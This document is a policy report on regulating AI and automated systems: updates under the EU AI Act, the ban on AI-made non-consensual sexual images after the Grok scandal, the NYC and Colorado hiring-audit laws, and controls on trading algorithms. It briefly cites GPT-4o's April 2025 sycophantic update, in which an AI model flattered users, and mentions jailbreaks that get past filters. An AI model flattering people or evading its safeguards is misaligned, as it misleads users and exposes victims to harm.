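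On this account, a recruitment tool can keep its identity when the vendor replaces the underlying model, but it becomes a different system when the retailer uses it for promotions. This matches the Act's emphasis on purpose and compliance. The role of planning is harder to explain. Suppose two vendors sell identical tools and later install the same update, which noticeably changes accuracy. If only one vendor planned the update, the other may have a new system in law, although the software is the same. Ferrario can include planned changes in the requirements, but then a system's identity depends partly on its paperwork. That is a reasonable way to decide who must carry out a new assessment, but it is less convincing as an account of what the system is.

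Ferrario would also combine the measures of a system's performance into an overall level, which the Act does not do. A combined level could make monitoring easier, but better accuracy could then hide worse treatment of one group. In one of his examples, a hospital's triage system is retrained nightly during an outbreak, while its provider adds new fairness constraints and explanations and hospital engineers make further changes. Its accuracy stays stable, but the explanations stop being useful to doctors. This failure would be easier to identify under the Act's separate requirements for accuracy and transparency than from a combined score.

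Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. If a recruitment tool proves biased with one retailer's settings, a regulator has to decide whether the finding applies to the vendor's other customers. The question also matters for older tools, because the exemption in Article 111 extends to other units of the same type and model.

### Updates that users cannot explain

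An update can leave a system legally the same and still confuse the people who rely on it. Hatherley calls this "update opacity", which occurs when experts cannot explain why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. For example, an applicant might be shortlisted in March but not in September with the same CV, and the recruiter might be unable to explain why.

Retraining can change a tool's decisions about many applicants without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions each make the right decision for 90% of applicants, but make their mistakes on different people. They will disagree about 20% of applicants, although a report on overall accuracy would show no change.

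According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the explanation for a change may not exist, may be inaccessible to the user, or may be too technical or too long to use. The Act helps mainly with the first problem, since Annex IV requires providers to document relevant changes throughout a system's life. But they keep that documentation for regulators. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, so the retailer should know what might change. It does not expressly require a notice when a particular update arrives.

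Ferrario and Hatherley reject notices about every update, because users would stop reading them. They propose thresholds so that each type of user hears only about changes that matter to their work. A recruitment vendor could, for instance, run both versions on 1,000 test applications and notify recruiters if more than 50 decisions change, or if the changes mainly affect one group. This would add little work for a vendor that already tests each version. The notice would not fully explain an individual rejection, but recruiters would know that their experience with the old version might mislead them.

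### Proposed criteria

In June 2026 the Commission was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends three criteria for deciding when a change is likely to affect compliance:

- The system gains new functions that create new or greater risks.
- Its behaviour or outputs change so that it performs its task significantly better or worse.
- Its behaviour or outputs change in a way that significantly affects matters such as bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret the results.

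The word "significantly" leaves much of the original uncertainty in place. CERRE suggests numerical thresholds where feasible, but does not propose any figures. It also sorts changes by the part of the system, or of the organisation around it, that they affect:

| Where the change occurs | CERRE's examples | Possible change to the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining on different data, new types of input | Training on attendance records |
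| System | Additional tools or data sources, revised instructions | Connecting the tool to employees' files |
| Safeguards | New filters or safety thresholds | Removing a filter that hides applicants' ages |
| Organisation | New arrangements for human oversight or monitoring | Letting the tool reject applicants without human review |

This classification shows where a change might create risk, but not whether the risk is serious. CERRE therefore also recommends listing changes that normally count as substantial and changes that normally don't, with worked examples. It suggests following the EU's guidance on medical software, which combines such examples with a flowchart, and draft guidance on cybersecurity, in which one factor is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product. For recruitment tools, the list of substantial changes could include a move from hiring to promotion decisions,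 and the other list could include retraining within documented limits for each group.

CERRE would keep routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification, partly so that providers do not fear improving their products. Because many small updates could add up to a large change, it suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on their combined effect. This check would be most useful if the vendor had to compare the current tool with the one it first assessed, because comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a gradual decline, as it can for medical devices.

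## The EU ban on AI-made sexual images without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban is in Article 5, which prohibits a short list of practices outright, whereas high-risk systems such as recruitment tools are legal if their providers meet the Act's requirements. A provider can breach the ban without wanting anyone to make such images if its safeguards are too weak, so an update that weakens them could turn a legal image generator into a banned one.

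### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, to undress others in photographs. They generated thousands of nude images, some of minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). X announced changes to reduce the spread of such images. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that these changes did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant. A company that offers one model through several interfaces has to apply such changes to all of them.

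Regulators first used existing laws. The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The UK's data protection and media regulators and the Irish Data Protection Commission also opened formal investigations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports. But the Digital Services Act applied to Grok only because X had built it into a platform. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the law may not cover separate "nudification" apps, which make people in ordinary photographs appear naked.

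The harm extends well beyond X. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites that host sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, including about one in six of the women. The 50 include members found through old search results for pages that had disappeared or may never have contained an image. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members, all women, still online. They also found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app next to a politician's biography or portrait.

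### How the ban became law

Before the new bans, EU law dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not change the list of banned practices. Several EU governments and groups in Parliament proposed extending the list. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, agreed on the new bans on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*).

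The new Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The person must have explicitly consented to the making of that particular material, so consent to the original photograph is not enough. Article 5(1b) exempts edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of a sexual act, such as brightening an existing nude photograph. The Act's list of definitions omits "intimate parts", so it could be disputed whether the provision covers, for example, an image that puts a colleague in a wet T-shirt.

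Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. It doesn't require an identifiable person, so it can cover realistic images of a child who does not exist. It makes an exception where national law provides a defence, which may cover medical or scientific purposes. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of hotlines that take reports of such material, adds that the defence can cover some criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. The testing exception matters because a provider may need to try to produce illegal images to check whether its filters stop them.

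### Four ways to write a prohibition

Article 5 defines unacceptable outcomes in several ways, and each requires a regulator to prove different things. The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) depends on both the technique and its effects. To apply it to GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025, a regulator would have to show that the flattery was a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique, although OpenAI had not planned it. The regulator would also have to show that the flattery materially distorted people's behaviour, led them to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. To monitor for this, a provider would need to estimate what users would have decided without the flattery.

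The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, in Article 5(1)(f), depends mainly on purpose, so a regulator does not have to show that the system is inaccurate or has harmed anyone. Software can become illegal on the day an update adds a feature that infers employees' moods from their voices. The weakness is that a provider can describe the purpose differently. The Act allows emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, an exception that EDRi considers opaque.

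Article 5(1)(h) bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but it does not ban the sale of these systems. The police may still use a system to find an abducted child, but they break the law if they use the same system to look for a shoplifter, so a regulator learns more from records of each search than from tests of the software. The police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority before each use. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours.

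The ban on non-consensual sexual images depends partly on foreseeable outcomes. A regulator can ask what users could readily make with a system and how well the provider prevents it. Both can change after release, so this kind of ban is the most relevant to adaptive AI systems.

### The conditions in Article 5(1a)

Somebody could misuse almost any capable image generator to make a fake nude image of a real person. Article 5(1a), in the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, therefore bans releasing a system in only two situations.

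The first is that making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. An advertising slogan such as "undress anyone" would be strong evidence of that purpose. Safeguards do not matter in this situation. A provider might try to avoid it by telling customers to upload only photographs of consenting adults, but it could still fall under the second situation, which has several elements:

- **A reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.** The outcome must result from the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. A provider can therefore be responsible for an ability that it never deliberately taught the model, or for a new button that makes an existing ability easy to use.
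- **No significant technical modification.** The user must be able to get the material without altering the system substantially. Rewording a request is not a technical modification. Retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs probably is a significant one, but the answer is less clear for a small add-on file that anyone can download and install in a minute.
- **Inadequate safeguards.** The system must lack "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

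All three elements must be present. The last one seems to require safeguards for both tasks, so a good filter is not enough if nobody acts on complaints. According to Paul, Weiss, the Omnibus's recitals discuss measures including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking both requests and finished images.

Deployers breach the ban only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate may break other laws, but probably not this one. The app's provider remains responsible under the Act even if all its customers are private individuals.

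Article 5 does not exempt open-source systems. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the older prohibitions concern AI systems rather than the models inside them. A developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without an app or filters might argue that they have not released a system. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of such open-weight models.

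### An app, a filtered model and an update

The first of three hypothetical products is an app advertised as able to undress people in any photograph. Its purpose alone is enough for the ban to apply, so the regulator does not need to measure how often the app works.

The second is a general image editor that people use for ten million edits a day. About 1,000 of these are attempts to undress a real person without consent. The model has learned enough about bodies that such images are foreseeable, so the product's legality depends on its safeguards. Its filters stop 99% of the attempts, and staff investigate complaints and fix weaknesses. The provider has a good argument that it complies, although about ten forbidden images still get through each day.

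The third product is the same editor after an update. Users had complained that the filters blocked swimwear and medical pictures, so the provider relaxed them. The filters now stop only 90% of the attempts, and 100 forbidden images get through each day. If people complain about these images and the provider doesn't fix the filters, it will struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

The provider might still argue that the ban doesn't apply, because Article 5 refers to "placing on the market", which the Act defines as *first* making a system available. The editor had adequate filters at that point. The Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't settle whether the ban applies, because it refers to the requirements for high-risk systems.

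There are good reasons to reject this argument. A duty to correct reported misuse makes sense only for a system that people are already using. Under this argument, a provider could also release a safe version and legally remove the filters a week later. The Commission's 2025 guidelines call for compliance throughout a system's life, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but Latvijas Banka notes that they do not cover the new prohibitions. The Commission could remove the doubt by stating in its new guidelines that Article 5 applies to every updated version.

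### Why the ban requires monitoring

The ban indirectly requires providers of image generators to monitor their systems, because they cannot correct misuse they do not know about or show that their filters are reliable without evidence. Article 5 does not mention a monitoring plan, logs or a schedule of checks. The explicit monitoring duty for high-risk systems has no practical effect before December 2027.

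The word "observed" weakens this duty. Taken alone, the duty would give providers a reason not to look for misuse, since they would only have to correct what they observe. The requirement to reliably prevent foreseeable misuse reduces that incentive, because a provider that never checks its filters has little evidence that they work.

Counting blocked attempts or checking random images would not be very useful. In the invented editor, the number of blocked attempts falls from 990 to 900 a day after the update, and the provider might wrongly conclude that fewer people are trying to misuse the product. Only 100 of the ten million daily edits are forbidden images that got through, so staff checking at random would have to look at 100,000 edits on average to find one.

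Testing each version before release is much more efficient. If the provider runs 300 typical abusive requests through both versions, it should expect about three failures with the old filters and 30 with the new ones. It needs far fewer cases than a hospital testing a sepsis model because it can create its own and knows that it should refuse all of them.

A fixed set of test requests cannot detect every problem, because users change their behaviour. If someone finds wording that evades the filters and posts it on a forum, the failure rate may rise sharply even if the system has not been updated. This is a form of drift, and complaints may be the first sign of it. The provider can then add the wording to its tests to check that later updates do not let it through again.

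Complaints miss some images, because a victim cannot report one that the user keeps on a private phone. Shultz and colleagues criticise existing EU rules for relying on victims to find the material and report it. The provider also cannot tell from an image whether the person shown consented to it. The provider could block all realistic nudity of real people, or require proof of identity and consent before allowing it.

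### "Reproducible", "reliably" and "adequate"

The Act sets no numerical tolerance for failures, whereas some laws on frontier models define catastrophic harm partly by the number of people killed or injured. Image generators usually produce a different result each time, so it is unclear when an outcome is "reproducible". Suppose a request gets past the filters in one of every 50 attempts on average. A regulator that tries it five times will probably see no failure, but a user who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one forbidden image (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A useful definition would consider how much effort a determined user needs, as well as how often a single attempt succeeds.

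The word "reliably" raises a similar problem of scale. Even if the invented editor stopped 99% of attempts, it would still produce 3,650 forbidden images a year. A small company with the same filters and ten attempts a day would produce about 37. A legal test based only on the percentage would treat the two companies alike. Counting only the images would require better filters for more popular products, which is reasonable if large companies can afford them.

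The number and range of a provider's tests limit how reliable it can claim its system is. If a provider runs 300 independent test requests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate for such requests is below about 1%. It would need about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence. Neither result covers types of request that the testers did not think of.

The meaning of "adequate" depends partly on how much legitimate use stricter filters would block. Suppose the editor's provider could stop 99.9% of attempts instead of 99%, but would wrongly block another 0.5% of legitimate edits. This would prevent nine more forbidden images a day and block about 50,000 more legitimate edits. One forbidden image can do far more harm than one blocked edit, so comparing these totals isn't enough to decide whether the stricter filter is better. But the example shows why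 EDRi worries about excessive filtering of sexual health information and consensual adult material.

EDRi also argues that providers should not be liable just because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system (trick it into ignoring its restrictions). The Act partly addresses this concern, because one successful trick does not show that the safeguards are inadequate. But once a trick has spread widely, further misuse is foreseeable. A provider that has ignored reports for months has a much weaker defence than one that fixed the problem within a day. The Act does not specify how quickly a provider must act. US and UK rules require the removal of non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues, but those rules cover the images, not the systems that make them.

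### The dispute over the procedure

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year. The first report, published by June 2026, identified a possible gap concerning sexual images. By then Parliament and the Council had agreed on the ban. The Commission found it too early to judge whether to add other practices, partly because nobody had reported any breaches of Article 5, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese government website. The Commission plans to look further at chatbots for self-help and emotional support.

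EDRi and its partners object that the EU used a rushed simplification law, the Omnibus, instead of this review. They say that it lacked a robust impact assessment and proper public consultation, and that a popular ban made a package of weaker safeguards look protective. They also point out that EU companies may still develop banned systems for export.

Michael McNamara, one of the members who led Parliament's work on the law, defended the Omnibus as a chance to fill a gap. Using it was faster than waiting for the review and then proposing a separate law. Some critics of the procedure supported the ban itself. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch but asked lawmakers to protect legitimate uses. AlgorithmWatch later joined EDRi's call to reject the Omnibus as a whole. More consultation might have produced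 the clearer wording on updates and filter failures that providers now need.

### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €140,000, even if its only product were a banned nudification app. For such a company, an order to withdraw the app could matter more than the fine.

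The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines when the ban took effect and will keep the consultation open until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers must therefore comply before they have the Commission's final interpretation.

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the ban. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, which lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

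The older prohibitions offer little guidance on how strictly authorities will act. They have applied since February 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them. The Forum says they became enforceable in August 2025, whereas digitalGOV's summary of the Commission's report says that the enforcement rules did not yet apply in June 2026. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The lack of reported breaches before then is weak evidence that companies were complying.

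The Commission is also questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach users through their platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The new ban may not cover app stores directly, because a store may not be "placing on the market" an app that its developer has already released elsewhere. Shultz and colleagues recommend separate duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. These duties would help most with small providers outside the EU, which may ignore a fine but still need to reach customers and collect payment.

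## Hiring tools in New York City and Colorado: audits for discrimination

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law of its kind in the world. Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that required companies to take care that their AI systems did not discriminate, but the state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. Most of the practical evidence therefore comes from New York City.

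### Which tools need an audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking or recommendation. The law covers such a tool only if its output is used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement about whom to hire or promote. The city's final rule limits this to employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight can argue that it needs no audit.

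New York City's law can require an audit even for software that only screens applicants at an early stage. It does not require one for software that searches stored CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied for a job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law (*Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

Employers may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must post a summary of the results and the date they began using the tool. At least ten business days before using it, they must tell applicants who live in the city which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

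The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The city does not approve auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The employer is responsible for having an audit, though the vendor may arrange it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could in theory lead to fines of up to $546,500 (500 + 364 × 1,500).

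### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, their selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.60 (30 ÷ 50). The auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

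For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 70 of them are men, it selects 7% of the men and 3% of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

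Local Law 144 sets no failing value for the ratio. The city's rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75% of Hispanic men but 25% of Asian women score above the median, so the Asian women's ratio is 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, because the law requires no particular action in response to an audit. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

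The city based its calculation on the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which do contain a threshold. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80, such as 0.60, as evidence of adverse impact. The employer may still have acted legally, since it can defend a selection method by showing that it is related to the job. A smaller gap, with a ratio above 0.80, may also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant.

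A fixed legal limit of 0.80 would be clearer but would work badly for small groups. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

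An employer can calculate an impact ratio as soon as the tool has made its selections, because the ratio, unlike the sensitivity of a sepsis model, requires no ground truth. But it doesn't measure whether the tool chose suitable people. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually have ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample.

The calculation requires applicants' sex and race, which some people do not disclose. Auditors are not allowed to infer either, and must leave these applicants out and report how many there were. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements, the groups covered and the choice of metrics among the law's problems. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for these audits.

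### Monthly retraining and pooled data

Local Law 144 does not mention retraining, and neither the law nor the city's rule defines when an updated tool becomes a different one that needs its own audit. EU law has a test for this, called "substantial modification", though it is hard to apply to a recruitment tool.

For example, a vendor might retrain its tool every month. Each month, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool selects half of the men. It also selects half of the women for the first nine months, but only 30% of them after the next retraining. At the end of the year, the auditor finds that the tool has selected 6,000 of 12,000 men and 5,400 of 12,000 women. The published ratio is 0.90, but the version in use has had a ratio of 0.60 for three months. If the fault had begun just after the audit, almost a year could have passed before the next audit.

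The rule allows an employer with three years of data to use all of it, which for this tool would average the results of 36 monthly versions. An employer may also restrict the audit to a shorter period, and the summary should then explain why. An auditor could use this option to examine the latest version separately, but an employer could also use it to leave out a quarter with poor results.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem in the same way. Suppose ten employers use one tool, each with 200 male and 200 female applicants. Nine select half of each group, while the tenth selects half of the men and 30% of the women. The pooled ratio for women is 0.96, and all ten employers may publish it if each has given the auditor its own data. No one has to publish the tenth employer's own ratio, which is 0.60.

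A pooled figure can even reverse the direction of the gap. In this example, both employers favour men:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 180 of 900 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Employer B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| Pooled | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) |

Women appear to have an advantage in the pooled data only because most of them applied to the employer that selects a larger share of its applicants. The same can happen when one company pools data from different jobs. The city does not require pooled data to come from similar jobs, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing between overall ratios and ratios for each position. Publishing both kinds of ratio would expose the problem, although the ratios for rarely advertised jobs would be unreliable.

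### Who complied

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have acted lawfully, because they may not use such a tool or may have decided that theirs has too little influence on hiring for the law to apply. The study calls the missing documents "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

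Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. Publishing a ratio of 0.60 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and not publishing carried little risk while the city rarely investigated. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises companies to consider having outside lawyers check existing audits in a "privileged review", which is meant to keep the findings confidential.

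In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report calling the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, especially since rejected applicants who never received a notice may not know that a tool was used.

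The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it does not show how many others should have done so.

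The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to check whether employers renewed their audits each year. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a way to find violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

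The city has since given the department more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the early priorities of the department's commissioner, Sam Levine, include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff could improve the checks on published audits, but employers still judge first whether the audit law covers them.

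### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, disability, race or sex. Companies that developed or used high-risk systems, including hiring tools, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A company that took reasonable care could therefore comply even if its tool discriminated.

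The Act would also have required employers to assess a tool's impact every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Like the EU AI Act, it made an exception for continued learning that was planned and documented in the first assessment. Employers would also have had to review each year whether the tool was causing discrimination, and report any they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

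None of these duties ever applied. The legislature first postponed them from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (*Navigating the New Landscape*, 2026). xAI, the company that develops Grok, then challenged the Act in court. LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. Senate Bill 26-189 repealed and replaced the 2024 provisions (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The governor signed it on 14 May 2026.

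The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, so employers have no duties yet under either version of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay this date, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) reported that the date was unchanged as of 20 November.

Colorado's new law covers tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing and loans. Developers must document a tool's intended uses and known limitations, and tell the companies that use it about material updates. Employers must tell applicants about the tool and, within 30 days of a rejection, describe its role in plain language. Applicants can correct false personal data and request "meaningful human review". The law drops the yearly impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on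 AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

| | New York City | Colorado's 2024 Act (never applied) | Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required check | Yearly impact ratios | Yearly impact assessment and review for discrimination | None for discrimination |
| After an update | No specific duty | New assessment within 90 days if the change is substantial | Developer notifies users of material updates |
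| Main duty | No use without an audit, publication and notice | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |

If the tool that is retrained monthly were used in Colorado in 2027, the employer might learn that it had changed, which New York's law does not ensure. But nobody would have to calculate the selection rate for women, even though it had fallen to 30%. A rejected woman could get an explanation and a human review of her application, but the review might reverse the decision without anyone correcting the tool. The employer could detect a problem by comparing how often reviewers reversed rejections of women and of men, but only among people who asked for a review.

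### Objections from business and civil-rights groups

Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws in Colorado's Senate, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive". His co-sponsor James Coleman argued that the replacement protects consumers and is reasonable for businesses to comply with.

Many businesses still object to the attorney general's draft rules for applying the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks for an estimate of the costs and for the duties under the rules to begin at least twelve months after the final version appears. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replies that this promise is not binding. Its complaint about timing is reasonable, since companies may receive the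 final rules only shortly before they have to comply. But the risk of early fines is smaller than it suggests, because until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups have raised similar concerns and warned of conflicts with existing laws. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

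In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, argues on civil-rights grounds for looking at results. She writes that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and that the legal test should be whether a tool measures what the job requires. New York's audit can show where to apply that test, but not whether a tool passes it, because an impact ratio contains no information about the job.

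In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intended them to. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves under the Civil Rights Act. Published ratios could help them, but an average that combines several employers' data over a year may hide which employer disadvantaged a group, and in which month.

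## Trading algorithms and bank models: live limits and periodic review

Some of the most detailed monitoring rules for automated systems apply to finance. A trading algorithm decides whether, when or at what price to buy or sell, often without a person approving each order. EU law requires firms to limit these orders before they reach the market and to monitor the algorithms in real time. US bank supervisors have instead relied on periodic reviews of models, such as those that predict whether borrowers will repay.

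### Knight Capital's faulty update

On 1 August 2012 a software update cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what happened. Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code, and nobody checked the work.

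The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order activated it. The old code no longer kept count of the shares already traded, so it went on sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading.

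Before the market opened, a Knight system sent 97 emails mentioning the error to staff, who did not act on them. During trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

A rule on market access already required Knight to have suitable controls. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to anything that could stop new orders. When Knight reviewed its controls, it did not consider whether the router might malfunction. It paid a $12 million penalty to settle the SEC's charges.

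### EU controls before, during and after trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out the EU's detailed rules for investment firms that use trading algorithms, whether or not the algorithms learn.

A person chosen by senior management must authorise each release or substantial update of an algorithm that executes orders before it happens. The firm must first test, away from the live system, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working under market stress. For each material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what changed, who made the change and who approved it. Such a record might have helped Knight's staff find the fault, and a second person's check could have prevented it.

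The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on how many financial instruments and trading venues it uses. Article 15 then requires automatic checks on every order:

- Price collars block orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes block unusually large orders.
- Message limits prevent the algorithm from flooding a venue with new, changed or cancelled orders.
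- Execution throttles switch the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it on again.

At Knight, a throttle on the rate of orders could have stopped the router, as could a limit on the firm's total exposure that blocked further orders. Limits on individual orders would not have been enough, because the router sent millions of orders that could each look ordinary.

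Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor its trading in real time. The monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds cost about $850,000. The deadline applies only to the alert. Staff must then act "as soon as possible", so a firm that spends half an hour deciding how to respond could still lose a great deal.

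Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, because otherwise it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty algorithm.

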